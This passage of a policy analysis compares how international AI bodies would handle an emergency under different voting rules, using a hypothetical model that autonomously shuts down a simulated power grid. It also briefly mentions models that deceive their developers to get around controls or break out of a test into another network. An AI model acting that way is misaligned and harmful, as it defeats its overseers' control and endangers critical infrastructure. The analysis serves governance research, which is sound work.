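| From $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | Free |

These limits are strict enough that they would have banned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. To enforce the limits, the agreement would also ban clusters of more than 16 top-grade AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

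A fixed computing limit allows more capable models over time, because better methods get more capability from the same amount of computing. If they halve the computing needed for a given capability every eight months, then after two years a legal training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP today. The agreement therefore needs a way to lower its limits quickly. Under Article III, a Director-General can change technical limits at once for thirty days, even though the Council acts by consensus and each member has a veto over the technical body.

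### Thirty days at a lower limit

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has approval for a training run of $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and has completed three quarters of it. The technical staff learn of a new training method that makes runs of this size dangerous. On day 0 the Director-General cuts the limit from $10^{24}$ to $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The laboratory saves its partly trained model and stops.

The Council now has until day 30 to make the lower limit permanent. The United States agrees. China suspects the evidence comes mostly from American tests, and it notices that the only large run affected is Chinese. China can block the change without voting against it by asking for more data until day 30. Without consensus, the change lapses and the limit goes back to $10^{24}$.

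The laboratory then has $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP left to run. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, would finish in about six days. The emergency power has delayed the model by a month, and the model is complete by day 36.

A month is still useful if the Council uses it to check the evidence, but the month depends on how far the members' veto extends. If a member can veto the Director-General's temporary changes, China could restart the run within hours. If the veto also covers approvals of individual runs, which cannot go ahead without approval, the United States could stop the Chinese run from resuming, and China could respond by blocking every American run above $10^{22}$ FLOP. This might produce a nearly complete halt that neither side had intended. MIRI would probably not mind, but the two governments might leave the agreement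 over it.

If the Director-General can reissue a thirty-day change on day 31, it could become permanent, as the WHO's temporary advice on polio nearly has.

Reversing the default would keep the lower limit in place unless every Council member voted to lift it. If each member independently favours keeping the limit with probability 0.6, the chances are as follows.

| Members of the Council | Limit survives if all must agree to keep it | Limit survives unless all vote to lift it |
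|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 84% |
| 3 | 22% | 94% |
| 5 | 8% | 99% |

The middle column supports MIRI's case for a small Council, since every new member with a veto makes renewal less likely. It also overstates the chance that rivals would agree, which could be as low as 20 percent if each side tends to oppose what the other wants. The danger in the right-hand column is that a mistaken limit would be very hard to remove. Both governments would then care intensely about who the Director-General was, and a dispute over the appointment could leave the post empty, as happened with the WTO's appeal judges.

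Most countries would have no vote on these decisions. Scher and colleagues expect other states to join because of American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives that expectation some support, since nearly every state has joined even though the treaty lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. A few determined holdouts would do more harm to MIRI's plan than to the treaty, because the plan has to stop every dangerous training run.

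The plan also concentrates power. Two governments would oversee nearly all the world's large collections of AI chips and restrict some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet, and that the plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they judge this risk smaller than the risk on the present course. The strength of the objection to concentrated power depends largely on how likely one thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent, as Scher and colleagues say many experts do, can accept far more unchecked authority than someone who puts it at one in a million.

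### A joint project with weighted votes

Forethought has suggested building advanced AI through an international project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States initially held most of the votes. A coalition led by the United States would develop the technology and weight its members' votes. The main advantage in an emergency is that the members would own the model, so they could halt it by instructing their own staff instead of asking a government to act against a private company.

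The exact weights matter a lot. Suppose the United States had 52 votes and four partners had 12 each. The United States could win any simple-majority vote alone, so its Banzhaf index would be 100 percent and the partners would have no formal power. If major decisions required two thirds of the votes, the United States would need two partners. Its index would fall to 48 percent, and each partner would have 13 percent.

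A stop order would be quick if the United States wanted one. If it did not, its partners could not pass one, because their 48 votes are too few under either threshold. The project could solve this by making the continuation of a risky training run a major decision. Any three partners could then stop the run by withholding their votes, because the United States and the remaining partner would have only 64. It is not obvious why the United States would agree to this, since it already hosts most of the leading companies and its partners would be asking for the power to stop technology that it could develop without them.

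Excluding China is the more serious weakness. The project could halt its own model but not a Chinese one, and its members might refuse to stop for fear of falling behind. If the project succeeded, a handful of governments would control the most capable AI in the world. Weighted votes protect the partners from each other to some extent, but they don't protect anyone outside the project.

### An emergency committee for AI

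A 2026 proposal would model an AI body on the WHO's Emergency Committee. This body would be the easiest of the three for states to join. If it kept the WHO's rules, a declaration would bind nobody, no rival could veto it, and every member state could take part.

Such a warning would help most with software flaws and hacking, where hospitals, banks and power companies can protect themselves once they know what to look for. It would help much less if a company was about to publish dangerous model weights, since the only people who could stop the release might be the ones ignoring the warning.

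The committee would also need its own evidence. Doctors in several countries can test patients for a virus, but an unreleased model may exist only on its developer's computers. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that countries could realistically work together to detect AI incidents and share information about them. A shared monitoring system could give the committee cases that developers had not reported.

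The objection about concentrated power applies here too, though less strongly. Even a mistaken declaration by one official could drive away many of a developer's customers. Giving the developer a hearing, as the WHO does for an affected state, would reduce that risk.

### What American opposition rules out

The United States would probably resist a UN version of this committee, since it left the WHO and voted against a panel that only writes reports. It can reasonably argue that a global body could be slow, that rivals could use it to hold back American companies, and that national regulators are closer to the firms they supervise. The November vote may have strengthened the worry about rivals, because Russia wrote the text and the United States lost. But an American regulator cannot stop a release in China, and Australia cannot rely on an American regulator to report an American agent in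 Australian systems.

In practice, the United States has objected more to being outvoted than to cooperating. It accepted the channel with China, which is reciprocal and leaves every decision to the United States. A veto on the Council would formally protect it from being outvoted, though MIRI's limits would shut down the business of its leading companies. A project with weighted voting would be easier for it to accept. Both would give the United States the power to protect its own developers, which is what worries other countries most.

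American policy may also change. The United States introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted by consensus in March 2024. A treaty would have to outlast several administrations, so its designers should be careful about writing one administration's preferences into a rule that only a consensus can change.

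## One AI emergency under each rule

Consider a hypothetical emergency that an AI body has to handle under each of the six rules in turn. The assumptions are:

- On day 0 an independent laboratory tells the body that an unreleased model, working without human help, has shut down a simulated regional power grid.
- The developer plans to publish the model's weights on day 10.
- The developer's home state disputes the result, because nobody was defending the simulated grid. It opposes every proposal but obeys any decision the body makes.
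- Most other members want to act, and they win every vote that the home state cannot block alone.
- Under weighted voting the home state has 16.5 percent of the votes, the American share at the IMF.
- The treaty covers all the decisions below, and a halt lasts 30 days.
- Under each rule, the body works as fast as the organisations that already use that rule.

The body has five decisions to make: whether to issue a public alert, halt the release, inspect the developer's computers, tighten a technical limit (such as the amount of computing above which a model needs approval), and find the home state in breach of a duty to have the model tested. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for joint emergency measures of this kind, including suspending hazardous research and halting dangerous deployments.

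The table shows the number of days from the test result to each decision. "Blocked" means that the home state's opposition alone would stop the decision, and the figure in brackets is the number of days the decision would take if the home state did not object.

| Rule | Alert | Halt | Inspection | Tighter limit | Finding of breach | Who could block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Blocked (3) | Blocked (11) | Blocked (11) | Blocked (over 542) | Blocked (11) | Any member, so the home state alone |
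| Simple majority | 12 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 12 | Half of the votes cast, or about a third of members by staying away |
| Weighted voting | 13 | 13 | 13 | Blocked (127) | 13 | Half of the votes cast; for the limit, the home state alone |
| Double majority | 14 months | 14 months | 14 months | 14 months | 14 months | Over a third of all votes, or half of either group |
| Delegated emergency power | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | No member, but the director can decline to act |
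| Reversed default | 1 | 8 | 5 | 23 | 30 | Only a large majority |

None of these organisations governs AI, so each figure comes from the nearest thing on record.

- **Consensus:** the UN's 72-hour silence procedure, the IEA's oil release of March 2026, and the WHO's unfinished annex on pathogens.
- **Simple majority:** the IAEA Board's 2025 finding against Iran and its 1993 demand for an inspection in North Korea.
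- **Weighted voting:** the IMF's loan to South Korea, and for the limit its 2009 allocation of SDRs, which needed 85 percent.
- **Double majority:** the Montreal Protocol's notice period and usual waiting time.
- **Delegated power:** the four days in May 2026 between the laboratory's identification of Bundibugyo virus and the WHO committee's meeting.
- **Reversed default:** the deadlines for challenge inspections, the IEA's oil-sharing plan and the snapback of sanctions on Iran.

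Many of these are the fastest cases available, so the table makes most of the rules look quicker than they usually are.

### Two days late

Only two rules halt the release before day 10. Consensus fails because the home state objects. A simple majority reaches a decision on day 12 and weighted voting on day 13, which is too late, although either procedure allows a vote within about three days. Most of the 12 or 13 days were spent writing a text and collecting support for it. A body with a standard halt order already drafted could probably vote in time. But the Board's 12 days in 2025 came after years of investigation, and a new AI body would not have that earlier work to rely on.

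An early vote is also risky under the Board's rules, because a rejected proposal normally can't be brought back for four months, and the weights would be public for most of that time. In most disputes the other members could outlast a boycott, but one would be more effective here because it would only have to last ten days.

Under a simple majority, demanding an inspection takes longer than finding a state in breach, and North Korea never admitted the inspectors anyway. The reversed default works much better. The Chemical Weapons Convention's deadlines for challenge inspections would give inspectors access within five days. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so a second test could be finished on day 9. Scher and colleagues base the challenge inspections in their draft treaty on the convention's, but they require the Executive Council to approve each one by consensus. Inspections would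 then no longer go ahead by default, and the United States or China could block one if it were the home state.

Under a reversed default, a halt begins only when the objection period ends. The snapback allowed 30 days for objections, so a halt on the same timetable would begin 20 days after publication.

The director could issue an alert in two days if the home state agreed that there was an emergency. Because the home state disputes the test, the director must first consult a committee, which brings the total to four days. WHO Directors-General have been much slower in practice, taking between 12 and 350 days from the first report of an outbreak to declare an emergency. The four days for a halt are hypothetical, because governments have never given the WHO the power to halt a product.

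The delay in tightening the limit does less damage, because a new limit would do little about a model the developer has already trained. A 14-month delay might be acceptable for a rule about that model's successors.

### When a body would first hear of the danger

The laboratory in this case reported the danger ten days before release. Current law would not require the developer to report it as an incident.

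In the European Union, most of the relevant deadlines are in a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to comply with the AI Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

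| Event | EU code | SB 53, if it is a critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous test result, no harm | No incident report | Does not normally count |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days |
| Serious cyberattack, or escape or theft of the model's weights | 5 days | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
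| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, unless the developer was running a test meant to provoke that behaviour. A simulated attack on a power grid fits none of the four. Under the EU code, a model that broke out of its test and into somebody else's network would probably trigger the five-day deadline, even before release, but it would not if it showed the same skill without leaving the test.

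Developers must also describe their risk assessments, but they can wait until release. SB 53 requires them to publish a summary by the time they deploy the model. The EU code requires a full report by the day the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can take another 15 business days if it sends an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. In the hypothetical case, the complete test results could reach the Commission on day 31, three weeks after anyone could download the model.

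If the body learned of the danger on day 10, even a director who acted in four days would be too late. Replacing weighted voting with delegated power saves nine days, but a duty to report dangerous test results immediately could save ten or more.

Outside testers may not fill the gap, because the EU code lets a developer delay publication of their findings from tests after release for 30 business days (about six weeks), and longer in exceptional cases. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and to state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments or international bodies.

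The EU code does provide one kind of early notice by requiring developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that authorities can use these estimates to plan a response. An AI body could use them to draft its halt order and choose its inspectors before day 0.

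More governments are adopting rules of this type. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states with incident-reporting laws for the most advanced models. But Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

### How well the precedents fit AI

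Private companies hold most of the evidence about AI models. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) observes that much of the most current data is proprietary and closely guarded. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies also have much of the expertise needed to interpret it. It describes SB 53 as a response to this problem, because the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives governments the means to check them.

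Two proposals would move day 0 much earlier. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested placing outside evaluators at the companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require governments to hand over the code and data for every large training run before it begins. Its technical body could then pause a run if the model showed worrying capabilities.

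The leading developers are also concentrated in two countries, the United States and China. The IAEA Board's findings concerned North Korea, Iran and Syria, none of which has a Security Council veto or controls a technology that the other members want. The 12 days in the table may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a board would act against either the United States or China. If the group of leading AI countries had only two members, a double majority would also give the home state a veto.

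Nobody can recall published weights, so a short delay does much more harm here than in the precedents. When the IAEA Board refers a state a month late, inspectors can still look for the uranium, and when parties to the Montreal Protocol act late, factories can still stop making the chemical. In this emergency, a halt on day 12 achieves almost nothing. The EU code lists withdrawal and recall among the steps a developer should take if a model's risks become unacceptable, but neither can retrieve a copy from someone else's computer.

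The choice between the rules would matter much less if the developer kept the weights and sold access through its own servers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down a system that is confined to data centres as relatively straightforward. A majority vote on day 12 would then leave the public exposed for two days.

Experts can also agree on a test's result but disagree about what it means. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a powerful new model to the public, the US government issued a directive against it. *The Law of Stop* reports that Anthropic contested the directive on the grounds that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic could have been right on all three points and the model could still have been dangerous. A laboratory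 test for Ebola virus leaves less room for such disagreement because it shows whether the virus is present, whereas a model's success against an undefended simulation does not show what it would do to a real power company.

A large scientific assessment would not settle such a dispute in time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose members approve its summaries line by line, takes five to seven years to produce a set of reports, and Pouget and colleagues warn that involving more participants makes an assessment slower. The body could instead agree in advance which score on which test justifies a halt. The EU code already asks developers to define measurable levels of risk, but each company sets its own and decides for itself whether to proceed. With shared levels, the home state could still argue that the laboratory had made a mistake, but it would find it harder to argue that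 the result did not matter.

### Changing one assumption at a time

**If the home state holds a veto,** simple majority, weighted voting and double majority fail however long the other members wait. The reversed default then ranks first for the halt, because the halt takes effect without a decision that the home state could veto. The home state could still veto an extension after 30 days. Delegated power keeps its four-day lead only if the veto does not cover the director's orders. Otherwise, the home state could cancel the halt the same day.

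**The alarm is false.** The ranking of the rules partly reverses. Consensus causes no unnecessary delay, and neither do the rules that act too late. A director's halt from day 4 to day 34 postpones a harmless release by 24 days, and a reversed default that starts the halt on day 8 postpones it by 28. But if inspectors finish testing and clear the model on day 9, the director can lift the halt before it delays the release. Under the reversed default, a large majority would have to vote to do so, which makes delegated power the better of the two fast rules.

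The body does not know on day 4 whether the alarm is false. Under the assumptions used earlier for the expert panel, one laboratory's report raises the chance of danger only to 21 percent. A halt is worthwhile if a missed danger would be at least four times as bad as a needless halt, a condition that a regional blackout seems to meet easily. But about four in five halts ordered on such evidence would be mistakes, and members might not tolerate that for long. If a second, independent laboratory agreed, the chance of danger would rise to 38 percent.

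**The developer loses heavily from the halt.** In the earlier compliance model, a government defies a decision when its loss from complying exceeds the value of its future cooperation, which was about 2.2 with quarterly decisions. If the home state would lose 3 from a 30-day delay, it defies the halt under every rule that lets others impose one. The two fast rules then lose their lead, and the alert, which the home state cannot undo, becomes more useful than the halt.

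A shorter halt could restore the original order. At the same daily cost, a seven-day halt would cost 0.7, which the home state would accept. But the home state may expect the body to renew the halt each week until the total reaches 3 again. The other members could also compensate the developer. If avoiding the attack were worth 2 to each of four other states, they could cover the missing 0.8 by paying 0.2 each. However, other developers might then announce dangerous releases, hoping to be paid to postpone them.

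### If the United States or China refuses

A halt on an American or Chinese model would have little effect under any of the rules if the government concerned won't enforce it. The body has no police, and either country could keep inspectors out. Neither has agreed to anything close to these powers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement. In November, the two countries' channel for warnings about serious incidents was still a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

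The objection applies less to the alert. If the director issues one on day 4, power companies in other countries have six days to disconnect vulnerable equipment and fix known flaws, whatever the home state thinks of the test. Under consensus they would get no official warning, so the decision rule matters even when a halt is impossible.

Governments that reject international orders sometimes restrain their own companies. Besides the directive of 12 June, *The Law of Stop* cites reports that OpenAI staggered a model's release that month at the Trump administration's request, and released it in July after a delay over cybersecurity concerns. An international alert could prompt a home government to use its existing powers, or strengthen the government's critics if it does nothing.

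A state government may also be involved. In November 2026 California's government published recommendations for the power to order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If this power became law, California, where several leading laboratories are based, could act on an alert that Washington had dismissed. Moses expects California to adopt some version of it but warns that the federal government is already challenging the state's AI laws.

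It also matters which of the two countries refuses. If the model is Chinese and China refuses, the other members get only a warning. If the model is American and the United States complies while China does not, the halt still gains some time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.
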